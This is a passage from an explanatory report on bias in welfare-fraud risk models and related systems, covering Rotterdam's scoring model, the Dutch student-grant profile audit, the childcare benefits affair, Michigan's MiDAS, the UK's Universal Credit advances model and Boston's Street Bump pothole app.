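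Speakers of less common languages were probably too rare in the data as well. The model had codes for 265 languages, but about half the people in the data had the code "0", whose meaning the city did not know. That left about 6,000 people, an average of about 24 per language. People with the code "0" were over-represented among the high scorers, and speakers of Dutch or Turkish were under-represented.

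### Caseworkers' opinions as data

Of the model's inputs, 54 (17%) were caseworkers' subjective judgements on matters such as a person's appearance and ability to persuade others. Caseworkers could also write general comments, which the system converted to 1 if they wrote anything and 0 if they left the field blank. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note praising their ambition. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would feed into a risk score.

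A comment field coded this way records only whether a caseworker wrote something. Caseworkers were less likely to comment on the attitude of people with weak Dutch, and in one of the journalists' tests this slightly raised the score of an invented migrant worker. Even a model trained on a perfect sample could not have distinguished praise from criticism.

### Changing one attribute at a time

In the first of two kinds of test, the journalists compared the scores of groups of real people in the training data, such as men and women. This shows how the model treats each group but not why, because women in the data may also differ from men in age or language skills.

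For the other test, they made copies of the whole dataset and changed only one attribute, for example making everybody a man in one copy and a woman in another. About 9% of the men and 11.3% of the women scored above the high-risk threshold, so being a woman made someone 1.25 times as likely to cross it. The table gives the main results as ratios of the shares above the threshold, except where it gives average scores.

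| Comparison | Real people in the data | Same people, with only this changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or strong Dutch | – | 2.22 |
| Language requirement not passed or passed | Almost 2 | More than 1.5 |
| Women or men | Average score 0.01 higher | 1.25 (average score almost 0.02 higher) |
| Parents or non-parents | Slightly more than 2 | 1.09 (one child, compared with the overall rate) |
| Financial problems or none | More than 2 | – |

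Parenthood itself had little effect. Parents scored much higher mostly because of other attributes that tend to go with having children, such as a history of relationships. The effect of being a woman, by contrast, was larger than the gap between the scores of real women and men, so other attributes must have partly offset it. Changing only people's ages raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, a much larger effect than gender had.

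The average effect of gender on the score can hide large differences between individuals. When Ceelie entered her details into a reconstruction of the system, changing the gender from male to female raised the score from somewhere above 0.4 to 0.5123, apparently several times the average increase.

Changing one attribute can also create people who are unlikely to exist, such as a man over 60 with a small child. The journalists identified more than 130 rules about which values could occur together and changed linked inputs at the same time. They also repeated the tests on artificial data that resembled the real records. The results were mostly similar, although in a simple comparison the artificial men were slightly more likely than the artificial women to score as high risk.

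These ratios don't measure how often each group was investigated. The journalists scored people in the training data, not the city's 30,000 recipients, and most investigations did not start with the model. If the model supplied a third of the cases and picked women at 1.25 times the rate of men, while the other methods selected both at the same rate, women would be only about 1.08 times as likely as men to face an investigation. Themed checks of single men could have cancelled or reversed this difference.

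### Combining attributes

To see how far such effects could add up, the journalists built profiles based partly on interviews with more than a dozen people who had been investigated. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list of 30,000 people ordered from lowest to highest risk. Anyone beyond about 27,000 was at risk of an investigation.

"Sara" was a single mother. Changing the man's gender to female moved the profile 4,542 places closer to an investigation. Having two children added 2,134 places, the end of a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959, for a final rank of 28,717. "Yusef" was a migrant from Iraq. Speaking Arabic and not Dutch added 3,396 places, sharing a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood added 5,245, and a caseworker's doubts about his job prospects added 3,290, for a final rank of 28,746.

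These ranks are approximate. The journalists did not have the city's list, so they generated 30,000 random scores with the average and spread Rotterdam had given them. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes.

The journalists then gave everyone in the training data the attributes of a migrant mother. More than 26% scored above the high-risk threshold, over five times as many as when everyone had the attributes of a single Dutch man. Nearly 50% scored above the lower threshold that the journalists estimated would apply to the city's actual recipients. These are extreme cases, not estimates for the average migrant mother, because the journalists deliberately combined attributes they already knew raised the score.

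### How much better than chance

Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than choosing people at random. If this means its checks found violations 50% more often, 1,000 checks would find about 315, compared with 210 for random checks. The other 685 people would go through an investigation that found nothing.

The city also shared a graph called an ROC curve, which plots the share of violators a model flags against the share of other people it flags. With random selection, the two shares are equal. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face who reviewed the graph for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

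That description is roughly consistent with a 50% improvement. Flagging the top 10% at that success rate would catch 15% of all violators and about 9% of everyone else, which is not far from equal. Finding 100 extra violations per 1,000 checks might still be useful to the city, but it may not have justified the unequal scores, which the city could have avoided by choosing people at random.

### Sample, labels and stand-ins for ethnicity

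Three faults could have contributed to the unequal scores, and correcting one would not correct the others.

The most obvious problem is a skewed sample. The trade publication Gemeente.nu suggests that it would have been more correct to train the model on data about all recipients, not only those the city had re-examined. But the city would have had to guess the outcomes for people it had never checked, which can also skew a model. Training only on the random checks would be a better remedy, although the city would then have much less data.

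Even a perfectly random sample would not have fixed the poor labels, because "yes fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate deceit. Rotterdam says that many violations come from a law requiring recipients to report small changes in their finances or living situation immediately, through a process that many of them do not understand. People with weak Dutch presumably find this harder. A model could therefore accurately predict that they break the rules more often, yet wrongly flag them as likely cheats.

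Whether this label is a bad one depends on what the city wants to do with the result. The mayor and aldermen insist in a letter to the city council, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), that a re-examination is not a fraud investigation. They describe it as a periodic conversation that mostly turns up errors to correct, and say that the city's fraud investigations do not use an algorithm. A label that includes mistakes is reasonable for finding errors early. But the city also issued 2,400 penalties in 2019, which could include fines or the loss of all benefits, so recipients had good reason to see an invitation to a re-examination as a threat.

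In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent committee convened by the nonprofit Algorithm Audit assessed which inputs a city may use in risk profiling. The committee considered it more acceptable to single out people with low literacy to help them than to subject them to strict checks. It judged that re-examinations were mainly strict checks, so it rejected low literacy as an input, along with gender, postcode and number of children.

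Even if the sample and labels were flawless, some inputs would still be open to the objection that they stand in for ethnicity. About 20 inputs concerned language, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights holds that selecting people as high risk on the basis of language is indirect discrimination by origin. Deleting these inputs might not be enough, because the model also used caseworkers' judgements of whether people were likely to find work soon, and caseworkers often judged this unlikely for people who had not passed the language requirement.

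The journalists' tests show that weak Dutch raises the score, but they cannot show which of these faults caused this. To find out, someone would need to compare the outcomes of random checks for people with weak and strong Dutch. The city declined to release outcomes by group, and no outcomes exist for people it never investigated.

### The replies and the end of the model

In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2022), a set of written answers to parliament, the interior minister relayed Rotterdam's justification for the model, which was that the city could not check every recipient within a year or two. The city also said that the model spared people with low scores some unnecessary paperwork and that an employee always carried out the investigation. The minister declined to judge whether the model was lawful. Employees can prevent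 a wrong conclusion, but the model selects people for questioning before an employee meets them.

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had criticised the system in 2021. Its summary, *gekleurde technologie*, warns that using low literacy as an input could bias the results. The office also found that the city had kept no traceable record of its ethical choices and did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations. That year the councillor Richard Moti nevertheless said there was "no bias in both the input and output".

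Rotterdam suspended the model later in 2021, after changing its selection of inputs four times, and began choosing people at random. The city accepted the journalists' overall findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but noted that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy. Accenture, the consulting firm that built the original version, had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in 2017. It responded to the findings by saying that it had "delivered a startup model" and handed it over when its contract ended in 2018.

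The city stopped developing a replacement in 2023. According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the Algorithm Register's official entry on the old model, the city could not rule out bias related to nationality or origin. The entry also states that the algorithm did not process age or health status. That contradicts Moti's August 2021 list of inputs, which began with age and included physical and psychological problems.

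El Aazani and colleagues advised cities to use simpler fraud models that they can explain to residents, and to keep running random checks to detect bias. They also considered age an acceptable input. That is awkward for Rotterdam, because age had the greatest influence on the scores there and the data on young people were the weakest. The committee had left data quality out of its assessment.

### Whether the list of inputs was warning enough

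Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that officials could have recognised the model's bias before deployment, without running it, by reading the list of inputs with Dutch welfare history in mind.

Van Schie and colleagues describe how, from the 1970s onwards, the Netherlands increasingly tied benefits to efforts to find work, and how those who did not comply were suspected of exploiting the system. Drawing on the historian Chelsea Schields, they add that publicly funded research in the 1970s linked Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on welfare. The model's inputs included a mother's age when her first child was born, the number of children, past partners and progress in learning Dutch. Van Schie and colleagues see these inputs as continuing old ideas about who deserves support. They also object that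 hardly any inputs concerned people's behaviour.

This history may help explain why the city kept such information, but the developers may have put it into the model simply because it was on file, without any particular idea of what a fraudster looks like. According to the register entry, the data came from the city's benefits administration and from its system for helping people back to work. Notes on someone's clothes or self-confidence make some sense in a file about job applications.

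The audit office's report offers some support for van Schie and colleagues' main claim. The office identified low literacy as a likely source of bias nearly two years before the journalists published their experiments. Anyone checking the list before 2017 could have raised the same concern with little effort.

But a list of inputs does not show whether each one raises or lowers the score, or by how much. Van Schie and colleagues also use a ranking of the inputs' importance, in which age has a value of 100 and being a woman 9.9. These values do not show whether women score higher or lower than men, and the city could calculate them only after training a model. A reader of the list might also have guessed some effects wrong, since Turkish speakers were under-represented among the high scorers and being single made little difference. Van Schie and colleagues' own reading came after the journalists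 had published their results, so it does not test what an official would have predicted.

They recommend their approach partly because numerical audits are often difficult before a system is in use. In Rotterdam, at least one such audit would have been fairly easy, because the city's code included a script to check whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the top 10% of scores. The city never ran it. It did run similar tests, found that some groups were over-represented, removed some of the inputs and kept using the model until 2021.

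## Who gets investigated for welfare fraud

The Rotterdam experiments showed how one model scored people, but not how often the city investigated each group. Most agencies can't supply investigation rates by ethnicity or migration background, because they don't record these characteristics. For the Dutch student-grant agency, the national statistics office supplied much of the missing data.

### Address checks on Dutch students

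Students in the Netherlands could qualify for a grant by living away from their parents, and some falsely claimed to do so. From 2012 to 2023, the Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the profile as a simple set of rules that scored each student from 0 to 180, using only their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents got higher scores. DUO treated everyone with 60 points or more as high risk, and its staff followed instructions on whom to investigate.

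Holstege and colleagues say that the profile lacked justification. Its distance rule has some common-sense appeal, since a student who really lives at home might register with an aunt a few streets away, but a student might also rent a room near home because the college is there. DUO used the profile on more than 350,000 students, and for over ten years nobody noticed that it disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background.

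#### Adding migration background from national statistics

When people raised concerns about bias, DUO asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for the origins of students who received the grant in five years. The office supplied totals rather than individual records, rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten. It counted students as having a non-European background if they or a parent were born outside Europe. The nonprofit Algorithm Audit used such totals in its original audit of the profile.

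The totals show that vocational students, and students who lived within 10 km of their parents, were more likely than others to have a non-European background. Age worked partly in the opposite direction, because the profile gave younger students more points but students aged 23 and over were more likely to have a non-European background. Education and distance were therefore probably the main sources of the skew. However, students with a non-European background were strongly over-represented among 15- to 18-year-olds who lived within a kilometre of their parents, and the profile gave this group extra points for both age and distance.

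Two students with the same education, age and distance always got the same score, whatever their background. An analyst who adjusted for these three characteristics would find no gap in scores, just as adjusting for neighbourhood hides redlining. In this sense, differing circumstances explain the whole gap, and the dispute is about whether they were a good enough reason to check people.

European law similarly treats a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group as indirect discrimination unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Stopping false claims is a legitimate aim, but whether the profile was an appropriate means depends on whether students with high scores broke the rules more often. Holstege and colleagues had outcomes for only the 3,179 students whom DUO had reviewed by hand. These outcomes are selective labels because the score had influenced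 who got a review. The researchers therefore compared how often the profile rated each group high risk, which requires no outcomes.

#### Looking for disadvantaged groups without demographic data

Most agencies cannot get help from a national statistics office, so Holstege and colleagues tested whether a clustering tool could have found the disadvantaged students without data on their origins. The tool starts with all students in one cluster. It then picks the cluster in which the ratings vary most, splits it into two groups of students with similar characteristics, and repeats this until further splits would make the clusters too small. They held back 20% of the students to test whether the differences between clusters were due to more than chance.

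The researchers ran the tool on 214,599 students who received the grant in 2014, and it produced three clusters. They used the national statistics only after the clustering, to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Students in the cluster | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at university, typically living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
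| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If background made no difference within a cluster, these figures suggest that about 28% of students with a non-European background were rated high risk, compared with 18% of the others, a ratio of roughly 1.5. The true ratio is probably higher, because even within a cluster, the students with the most points are likely to have the characteristics associated with a non-European background.

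The size of the gap also depends on which students are counted. The analysis leaves out 34,050 students whom the profile could not rate, for example because DUO did not know how far away their parents lived. DUO gave these students low priority for checks. If many of them had parents abroad, the gap among all grant recipients would be smaller than the gap among rated students. By 2019 only vocational students could get the grant, so comparing recipients in that year cannot show the effect of giving vocational students higher scores than university students.

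The ratings also don't show whom DUO investigated. The profile rated about 42,600 students as high risk in 2014, but DUO reviewed only 3,179 students. Staff must have passed over most of the high-risk students, which could have widened or narrowed the gap.

The result is less impressive as a test of the tool, because Holstege and colleagues gave it the profile's three inputs and the resulting ratings, so the clusters largely restate the rules. Anyone who read the rules could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would score high. The link to migration background came entirely from Statistics Netherlands. The tool might be more useful for a model such as Rotterdam's, which is too complex for anyone to understand by reading it. But it would probably miss small groups, because the researchers set the minimum cluster size at 5,000 students or more. They recommend it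 as a starting point for human experts and say it cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself.

In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan. The chair of the Dutch data protection authority has warned that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in the agencies that carry out government policy.

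### The childcare benefits affair

Unlike DUO's profile, the Dutch tax authority's system for childcare benefits used information about applicants' origins, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article on fraud detection algorithms. The system, which the authority adopted in 2013, processed data on whether applicants had a second nationality and associated ethnic minorities and people on low incomes with a higher risk of fraud.

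The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud, and these groups were over-represented among them. It told parents to repay their benefits along with fines, often thousands of euros that they did not have. Parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out why they were under suspicion or which document was missing. According to Gilman, most of the accusations resulted from administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting. Better selection would have helped parents whom the authority picked because of a second nationality, but not parents who lost everything over a missing signature, because their harm came from what happened after selection.

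Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times more likely to be identified for fraud, but does not say whether this compares them with other benefit recipients or with the whole population. If it is the whole population, part of the gap would reflect who uses childcare benefits. Even among recipients, income could explain some of the gap. The state paid up to 90% of childcare costs for low-income households, so an official who looked only for large payments would also have picked many poor families, and a larger share of migrant families than of other families if migrants were poorer on average.

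The ratio matters more for judging how many people the system affected than for judging whether it was discriminatory. Treating a second nationality as a sign of fraud directly disadvantages dual nationals, which is clear without national statistics.

Gilman reports that officials misled parliament and the public about the system. A parliamentary inquiry later criticised a "basic attitude of mistrust", which it traced to an assumption that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised victims up to €30,000 each, but payment has been slow. Gilman also lists suicides among the consequences, along with more than 1,600 children who went into foster care, but doesn't estimate how many of those children would have gone into care anyway.

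### Automated accusations in the United States

Also in 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system for unemployment insurance. The Dutch systems helped officials choose whom to check, but MiDAS issued fraud findings automatically. The state laid off a third of the agency's staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state accused more than 40,000 people of fraud and demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest.

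One cause of the errors was that MiDAS spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in five weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would count $500 in earnings for each of the 13 weeks, so a claimant who truthfully reported no income for the last eight would appear to be hiding $4,000.

MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It searched up to six years back, so many of these people no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to log in. The agency did not write, email or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. If claimants did not answer, MiDAS recorded fraud. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 of these decisions and found that 93% did not involve fraud.

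Gilman argues that fraud detection algorithms wrongly accuse Black and other marginalised claimants at higher rates, but the Michigan figures in the article are not broken down by race. The design of MiDAS suggests that it singled out people with uneven earnings and people who had stopped checking their accounts. Whether this affected some ethnic groups more than others depends on who does irregular work in Michigan.

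Managers at the agency complained about administrative judges who had criticised MiDAS. The agency stopped the automated decisions only in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a class action and the press. In 2017 Michigan refunded $20.8 million, passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud decisions, and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A class action against the agency produced a further $20 million in 2024. The number of resulting bankruptcies is uncertain, with Gilman's figures ranging from more than 1,000 to over 11,000.

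Gilman acknowledges that fraud is a problem. Thieves took an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total paid, and Gilman attributes most current benefits fraud to organised criminals who use stolen identities. An agency that looks for such fraud among ordinary claimants may suspect the victims, because the false claims are in their names. Gilman also mentions other kinds of failure, such as an Indian system that wrongly recorded slum dwellers as car owners, so that they lost their subsidised food.

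Some recent anti-fraud measures in the United States apply to whole states. After criminals stole large sums from food, housing and other programmes in Minnesota, the Trump administration used the scandal to justify freezing childcare and welfare funding in Democratic-led states that, according to Gilman, had no connection to the crimes. One freeze, in January 2026, covered $10 billion in five states. Officials chose the states before anyone assessed individual claimants, as happened with neighbourhoods in the Dutch projects that used SyRI. A family in one of these states could lose support without being suspected of fraud, and would not appear in any count of investigations.

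### Universal Credit advances in the UK

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published more detailed comparisons than the other agencies. They cover advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their costs until the first regular payment, and they repay it later. Since 2021, a machine learning model has estimated the probability that each request is fraudulent.

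DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that the model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee also receives some randomly chosen requests and sees neither the score nor the reason for the referral. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, likewise found that caseworkers do not see the risk score, and concluded that it does not influence the outcome of their review. Withholding this information guards against employees just agreeing with the model, but it does not affect who has to go through a review.

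The assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and gives two ratios for each group, both relative to a comparison group. The first compares how often the model referred requests. The second compares how often an employee then refused to pay the referred requests. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral, so the refusal rate is in effect a hit rate.

| Group | Compared with | Referrals | Correct referrals |
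|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

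The most striking figure is for people aged 66 and over, but it is the least important because they made up only 0.1% of the data. People that age can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, for example through a younger partner.

#### Nationality

The model referred requests from non-UK nationals more than twice as often as those from UK nationals, but employees refused almost the same share of referred requests from each group. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes both older claimants and non-UK nationals as over-referred. For non-UK nationals, this is true if their share of referrals is compared with their share of everyone who asked for an advance, but not if it is compared with their share of the people whose requests employees refused after a referral.

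Similar hit rates do not prove that the model applied the same standard to both groups, because of infra-marginality. The refusals are also an imperfect label. A review may require more documents, which recent arrivals may find harder to produce. If employees refused some honest requests for this reason, the true hit rate for non-UK nationals would be lower than the recorded one.

Whatever the cause, the burden on honest people was uneven. Together, the two ratios imply that non-UK nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have a request referred and then approved.

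The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, looked into the model and closed the case in August 2026. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA reports that DWP assured it, through classified information, that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage.

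That conclusion doesn't follow from the assurance. DUO's profile did not use migration background either, but other characteristics acted as proxies for it. DWP's own figures show a large gap between UK and non-UK nationals. The gap may come entirely from non-EU nationals, but the assessment groups all non-UK nationals together, so the public cannot check.

#### Couples and people with an illness

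DWP treats a group's two ratios as consistent if both are above one or both are below one. It was concerned about claimants over 45 because the model referred them more often even though employees refused a smaller share of their requests. For couples and people with an illness, both ratios were below one, which DWP called a "good" outcome.

This test is too lenient. The model referred couples' requests 83% as often as those of single claimants, but employees were only about a quarter as likely to refuse them after a referral. DWP took a ratio of 0.86 on the same measure for people aged 45 to 54 as a sign that the model was not working well. The ratio for couples is much lower, so the model may well refer too many of them. The figures suggest that it also refers too many people with an illness, though to a lesser degree, even though it refers them less often than others.

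Overall, DWP had minimal concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment and decided to keep the model. It also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

#### What the missing ethnicity data conceal

Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP tested. Claimants can answer optional questions about topics such as ethnicity, but DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group has responded. Fewer than 70% of the claimants whom the model rated high risk had done so.

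The 70% rule makes good statistical sense. Suppose the model refers 1,000 people, and 600 of them state their ethnicity, including 120 who belong to a minority. The minority makes up 20% of those who answered, but it could make up anywhere from 12% to 52% of all referrals, depending on the ethnicity of the 400 who did not answer. If the minority makes up 25% of all applicants, nobody can tell whether the model over- or under-represents it.

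But the rule leaves a gap in the data on the people being checked. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) reports that Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". This may be too pessimistic. The Dutch statistics office gave DUO totals by origin without disclosing any individual's background, and researchers estimated racial gaps in US tax audits from names and neighbourhoods. Both methods have weaknesses, but either would reveal more than a questionnaire that people under review tend to leave blank.

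Outsiders cannot easily do this work. DWP published an official record of the model under a government transparency standard but withheld the model's architecture, and Trendall counted redactions in 17 fields. DWP believes the missing details could help people defraud it. An earlier internal analysis became public only through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a charity. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that this analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, also reports disparities in DWP's pilot models.

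### When a check counts as an investigation

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it included no rates.

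This is compatible with the advances model, which refers payment requests to an employee who decides whether to pay them, not to a fraud investigator. Rotterdam's mayor and aldermen made a similar distinction between re-examinations and fraud investigations. The distinction matters legally because a fraud investigation can lead to prosecution, but it matters less for measuring representation harm. Someone who has to find extra documents while waiting for money bears a burden whatever the agency calls the procedure, and an investigation rate that left out such reviews would miss most of the people the model affects.

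Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to identify existing Universal Credit claims for review. DWP said staff would make all the decisions, but researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. A review is not formally a fraud investigation, so the test does not contradict the written answer.

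The test could eventually affect far more people than the advances model. The National Audit Office says about 6,000 staff work on these reviews. The reviews cover a benefit that cost £79.2 billion in 2025–26, compared with £0.8 billion in advances the year before. The best time for an agency to start measuring the effect on different groups is during the test, while it can still compare the model's choices with the reviews that staff would have chosen without it.

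### The case for risk-based checks

DWP has a reasonable argument for choosing cases by risk. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments of Universal Credit at £6.7 billion in 2025–26, or 8.5% of spending on it, and most of this was suspected fraud. Checking nobody would increase the losses, while demanding full proof from everybody would delay payments to many honest people. The remaining options are random checks and risk-based ones, and DWP says its advances model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraudulent requests.

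(DWP describes the sample as combining high- and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it drew the same fraction of each, since the model could not be more than twice as effective as a sample in which half the requests were high-risk.)

If 5% of requests are fraudulent, DWP would need 2,000 random checks to find 100 of them, and 1,900 honest people would be reviewed for nothing. With the model, it would need about 690 checks, about 590 of them on honest people.

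A group that the model refers more often than average could still face fewer checks than it would if DWP chose people at random. Non-UK nationals are referred at most 2.27 times as often as the average claimant, but DWP would have to make 2.9 times as many random checks to find the same amount of fraud. They would therefore face at least 20% fewer checks under the model. Claimants aged 55 to 65 would face roughly as many checks or fewer, and only those aged 66 and over would clearly face more.

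The argument depends on DWP using the model to make fewer checks. If DWP makes the same number of checks, it will find more fraud with the model, but non-UK nationals will face more checks than under random selection. The second case is often more realistic, because agencies usually plan around their staff and budgets. An agency that defends a model on the grounds that it spares honest people should be able to show that the total number of checks fell.

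The direct gains from the advances model have also been small. DWP told the Public Accounts Committee that the model had saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that employees then refused. That is at most about £700 per refusal. DWP did not tell Trendall whether the savings had exceeded the model's cost. Estimated losses on advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to between zero and £60 million in 2024–25, but DWP attributes far more of the prevented fraud to its controls as a whole than to the model directly. Some fraudsters may have stopped trying because they expected a check, and a count of refusals would not include them.

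The same estimates allow a rough guess at how many referrals were wrong. Fraud and error made up at most 7.5% of the money paid in advances. If the share of requests was similar, the model's hit rate was no more than about 22%, so at least three-quarters of the people it referred had done nothing wrong. DWP points out that the median delay for those it then paid was only one day. For most people this is a much smaller burden than the months of questioning in Rotterdam or the debts in the childcare affair. However, the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and it leaves out honest people whose requests employees refused.

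Fraud rates, like investigation rates, depend on what they are measured against. The October 2026 written answer put benefit fraud at 2.2%, while the National Audit Office gives 4.2% for the same year. Both figures represent about £6.8 billion. The lower one is a share of all benefit spending, and the higher one excludes spending on the State Pension, where fraud is rare. The higher figure is the better one for estimating how much risk-based checks of working-age benefits could save.

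Officials' mistakes, rather than claimants' dishonesty, caused £1.1 billion of overpayments in 2025–26. The National Audit Office also disputes that claimants were responsible for some of the errors DWP attributes to them, such as failing to declare another benefit that DWP itself was paying. A model trained on these labels would count the department's oversights as claimants' errors. People also received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for, mostly because they had not reported a change such as a worsening disability. About a fifth of those on Disability Living Allowance were getting too little. If DWP also chose cases for review by the likelihood of underpayment, groups over-represented among those cases would benefit.

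These estimates come from random samples, which in 2025–26 covered benefits accounting for 91% of spending. DWP could use the same samples to check its new model for selecting Universal Credit reviews. By comparing a group's share of the model's reviews with its share of the overpayments in the random sample, DWP could tell whether the model's selections reflected the pattern of overpayments or added a skew. It may already have the information it needs to do this for age and nationality. For ethnicity, more claimants would have to answer the optional questions, or a statistics office would have to link the records, as one did in the Netherlands.

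## Who is missing from crowd-sourced city data

The usual worry with crowd-sourced city data is that some groups get too little official attention, whereas benefit recipients mostly object to getting too much. The pothole example in Weerts's lecture notes closely resembles Street Bump, an app that Boston's city government and outside developers built between 2010 and 2012.

### How Street Bump detected potholes

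To use Street Bump, a driver started the app, put the phone on the dashboard or in a cup holder, and drove. According to the City of Boston's *Street Bump Mobile Application Terms of Service*, the phone's accelerometer, a sensor that measures sudden movements, registered vertical jolts above a threshold, such as 0.4 times the force of gravity. For each jolt, the app saved about 1.25 seconds of readings and the phone's location. The driver uploaded the data at the end of the trip.

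The city's software then discarded doubtful jolts, such as those recorded at speeds below about 5 miles per hour or with an imprecise location. The app also rejected trips shorter than a quarter of a mile, in case someone was demonstrating it by running around the office.

A single jolt was still weak evidence, because the driver might have picked up the phone. Carrera, Guerin and Thorp explain in *By the People, for the People* that they designed the original app to rely on other drivers hitting the same spot. According to MPR News' *Potholes?* (2012), the system recognised a pothole once at least three people had hit a bump there. The terms of service mention three bumps only as an example and add that three in a week are better evidence than three in a year, so the actual rule may have been more complicated.

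### How a three-person rule widens the gap

Suppose that cars with the app running pass a certain pothole 1.5 times a week on average. Suppose also that the passes are independent, that each involves a different person, and that every pass registers. The number of passes then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least three in a week is

1 − e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2) ≈ 19%.

The terms in the brackets stand for zero, one and two passes. In a neighbourhood with a quarter as many app users, the average is 0.375 passes and the chance of detection is about 0.7%, so detection is 29 times less likely.

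| Average passes per week | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 78% | 19% |
| 0.375 | 31% | 0.7% |
| 15 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 3.75 | 98% | 72% |

If a single hit were enough, the gap in detection would be only 2.5-fold, but the city would send crews out whenever someone dropped a phone. Requiring more than one hit reduces these false alarms but also makes the city miss potholes on quiet streets.

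The gap is widest when the app is rare everywhere, as a new app usually is. With ten times as many users in both neighbourhoods (the last two rows), the chances rise to almost 100% and 72%. The chances also improve over time, since a pothole stays where it is. But if the server processed each week's data separately, it would take about five weeks on average to find the first pothole and almost three years to find the second.

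The size of the gap also depends on the assumptions. Drivers swerve around potholes they know, and if half of all passes fail to register, the gap grows from 29-fold to about 42-fold. On a quiet street, the same two or three commuters may also make all the passes, and a rule that requires different people would count each of them only once.

### Crawford's warning and Boston's record

Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft Research, gave a talk on hidden biases at a conference in California on 28 February 2013 (Microsoft Research, *Exploring the Biases of Big Data*). Discussing Street Bump, Crawford said smartphones were more common in the wealthier parts of Boston and less common among older people, so "we might see a future" in which wealthy areas with young residents got more attention and resources (press report quoted in Reich, 2013, *Street Bumps, Big Data, and Educational Inequality*).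 Crawford later warned in the *Harvard Business Review* of entrenching inequities in an era when "personal devices are seen as proxies for public needs" (quoted in Downes).

This was a warning about what could happen. None of the accounts of Street Bump reports that repairs shifted towards richer neighbourhoods or gives the figures needed to rule that out.

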